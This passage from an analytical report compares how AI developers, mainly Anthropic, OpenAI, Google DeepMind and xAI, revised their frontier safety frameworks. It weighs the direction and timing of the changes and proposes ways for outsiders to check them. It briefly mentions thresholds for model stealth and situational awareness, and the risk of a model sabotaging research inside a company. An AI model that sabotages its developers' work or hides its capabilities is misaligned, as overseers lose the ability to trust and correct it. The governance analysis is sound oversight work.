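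OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, described its current safeguards, from isolated test environments to monitoring after release. That description is useful, but it does not replace a rule about what the company must do next time.

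### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI first published their study of twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They scored each company on every criterion in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. For each of the 780 judgements, a researcher chose one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

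No company scored above 34%, but the group estimated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. This suggests that many of the low scores reflect companies' choices as well as immature science. The largest gap was in governance, where companies could copy practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation.

Google DeepMind and xAI both updated their frameworks during the study, with Google DeepMind moving from version 2.0 to 3.0. The researchers compared the versions and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

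| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from historical rates |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety cases after release | Google will update them | Google may update them if it considers this necessary |
| Competitors' models | No allowance | Google may consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors |
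| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

Some of these changes could be sensible, since a figure such as a doubling is of little use if nobody can measure it, and councils change their names. But Google could have kept the named councils and the promise to update safety cases without more precise measurements.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to allow outside testing of its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version dropped the promise of outside testing and said that the company "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

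The scores are limited evidence of weakening. A threshold set far too high can still score well. Stelling and colleagues gave firm promises more credit than discretionary ones, so a company loses points for replacing a promise it would have broken with an honest "may". SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Readers can check the reasoning because the group published its quotations and explanations for every score. The comparisons between versions are more persuasive than the totals because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

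The study covered Google's framework only up to version 3.0. In April 2026, Google replaced its exploratory levels for misalignment with a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Stelling and colleagues had criticised Google for saying that it was researching safeguards against loss of control without specifying any. Google must now at least assess the residual risk when a model reaches the new level, which is a more definite consequence than before, although the level's definition remains vague.

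### Four kinds of change

A revision can clarify a threshold's definition, raise or lower the threshold, change what happens when a model crosses it, or remove a category. Raising a threshold means a model must be more capable to cross it, so the company applies safeguards later.

| Revision | Kind of change | Effect on the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Consequence | More tests and faster preparation, but no automatic safeguards |
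| Anthropic, October 2024: affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Bar, in an unclear direction | Must argue that a model is far enough below a threshold, but can choose the evidence |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI research threshold split | Clearer definition | Separate safeguards for two different abilities |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Low and Medium removed | Clearer definition | Little change |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks moved | Category removed | No High or Critical level to trigger safeguards |
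| Anthropic, May 2025: more kinds of insider excluded from ASL-3 security | Consequence | Fewer kinds of thief to guard against |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause dropped | Consequence | May continue with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry |
| Anthropic, February 2026: one AI research threshold replaces two | Higher bar | No required case when a model can replace an entry-level researcher |
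| Anthropic, February 2026: radiological and nuclear risks dropped | Category removed | No planned response to these risks in the policy |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: exploratory levels become a TCL | Consequence | Must assess residual risk |
| Anthropic, May 2026: higher biological threshold redefined | Bar, in an unclear direction | Same safeguards, but for a different set of models |

Changes to the consequences of reaching a threshold are easy to miss because the threshold's wording can stay the same. Anthropic's May 2025 policy kept the previous version's definitions but changed a footnote about which thieves the company had to guard against.

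A single revision can also combine different kinds of change. OpenAI's 2025 revision clarified its levels and removed categories, and the company described all of it as making the framework sharper. Readers therefore have to assess each change separately.

### Revisions made close to a threshold

Several of these changes came when models were already near the thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

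Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing a model would not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made them before it was about to need the safeguards.

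The 2026 rewrite removed Anthropic's entry-level research threshold two weeks after the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its biological threshold, three months after finding that its automated tests for that level were largely saturated.

The timing alone doesn't show whether a company revised its thresholds in good faith. People discover that a definition is ambiguous when they first have to apply it, so even an honest company would revise its thresholds most often when models were close to them, and a company trying to avoid the safeguards would do so at the same time because that is when they start to cost money.

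The direction of the changes is more informative. If a company were only correcting mistakes, some corrections near a threshold should make the policy stricter. At Anthropic, the security change, the new research threshold and the removal of the pause promise all reduced the company's duties, while the effect of the biological change is unclear. Its conduct has been better than that pattern suggests, because near its thresholds it has tended to do more than its policy required. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution, and it wrote cases about sabotage for models that it had found to be below the research threshold. Exceeding a loosened policy is safer than falling short of a tightened one, but it leaves the public more dependent on the company's judgement.

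### The argument over the pause

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86*.

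The statement is good evidence that the change damaged trust in Anthropic among people who otherwise disagree. It is weaker evidence that the change made the public less safe, because the signatories may have signed for different reasons. For example, someone who wants faster progress could object to what they see as hypocrisy without wanting Anthropic to pause.

The dispute is partly about how firm the promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think that Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. The opening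 sentence of the 2025 policy gave readers good reason to think the promise was firm, despite what a later footnote allowed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: its thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and a company acting alone could not meet the requirements planned for higher levels. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

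These reasons support different changes. Ambiguity is a reason to rewrite a definition, or to apply safeguards when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic had already done, but it is a weak reason to drop a pause. The argument relevant to pausing is that one company cannot meet the requirements alone, and it depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued.

Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's concern that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. That is a serious problem for any strict rule. OpenAI's experience is a partial counterexample, since it declared Astra Critical under a policy that required a halt. But OpenAI also continued some of the work, so a strict consequence may encourage a company to interpret the rule loosely even when its finding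 is honest.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the dropped promise. They came to prefer dropping it to the alternatives because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it will not keep. Stelling and colleagues contrasted the extensive public explanation for this change with the unexplained changes at other companies.

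Honesty is a good reason to retreat openly rather than secretly, but it does not show that Anthropic had to retreat this far. The company could have kept a narrower promise, such as a pause of a fixed length while outsiders reviewed its safeguards. Williams and Freund themselves suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it kept.

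The rewrite also weakened the safeguards required when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only in cases that depend on evidence about its competitors, which it will often lack.

### How to check a revision

A reader can first look for a published comparison of the old and new versions. Anthropic's policy page has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, which contained the biggest changes. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table listing each old commitment and whether the company had kept, changed or dropped it would be more useful. OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days of any material update to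 its legal framework, and it could make the same promise for the Preparedness Framework.

The company should also give a reason for each change, tied to evidence. Anthropic's explanation for excluding insiders meets much of this standard, because it identifies the threat and explains why insiders matter little to it. Its explanation for the new biological threshold does not, because any change could be meant to "better track" a threat. It also helps to ask whether the reason would have been as convincing a year earlier, when no model was near the threshold.

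The most revealing check on a revision is to apply both the old and new thresholds to current models. If a model crosses both or neither, the revision has not yet made a difference. If it crosses only the new one, the revision has made the policy stricter. If it crosses only the old one, the company has removed a duty it would otherwise have now, and should have to provide much stronger evidence for the change.

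Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 below its current biological threshold, but the model might have crossed the threshold as worded in March 2025, because Anthropic thought it could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic had also expected near-future models to be able to cross its entry-level research threshold, but since February 2026 it has not had to determine whether any of them did. It could answer both questions in its next Risk Report with little extra work, since it already has most of the test results.

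The last check is whether anyone outside the company approved the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but a company can follow its procedures while weakening them. It would be better to give an independent reviewer the draft a month in advance and let the reviewer publish an opinion on which duties the draft reduces.

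OpenAI's promised revision will be a hard case for all four checks, because the company already has models above its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI could reasonably replace the order to halt development with detailed requirements for continuing safely, which would be clearer than the current rule. But it should publish Astra's rating under both the old and new definitions. If Astra were no longer Critical under the new definition, OpenAI would need to show that it had misjudged the danger in 2025, not just that the old rule had become inconvenient.
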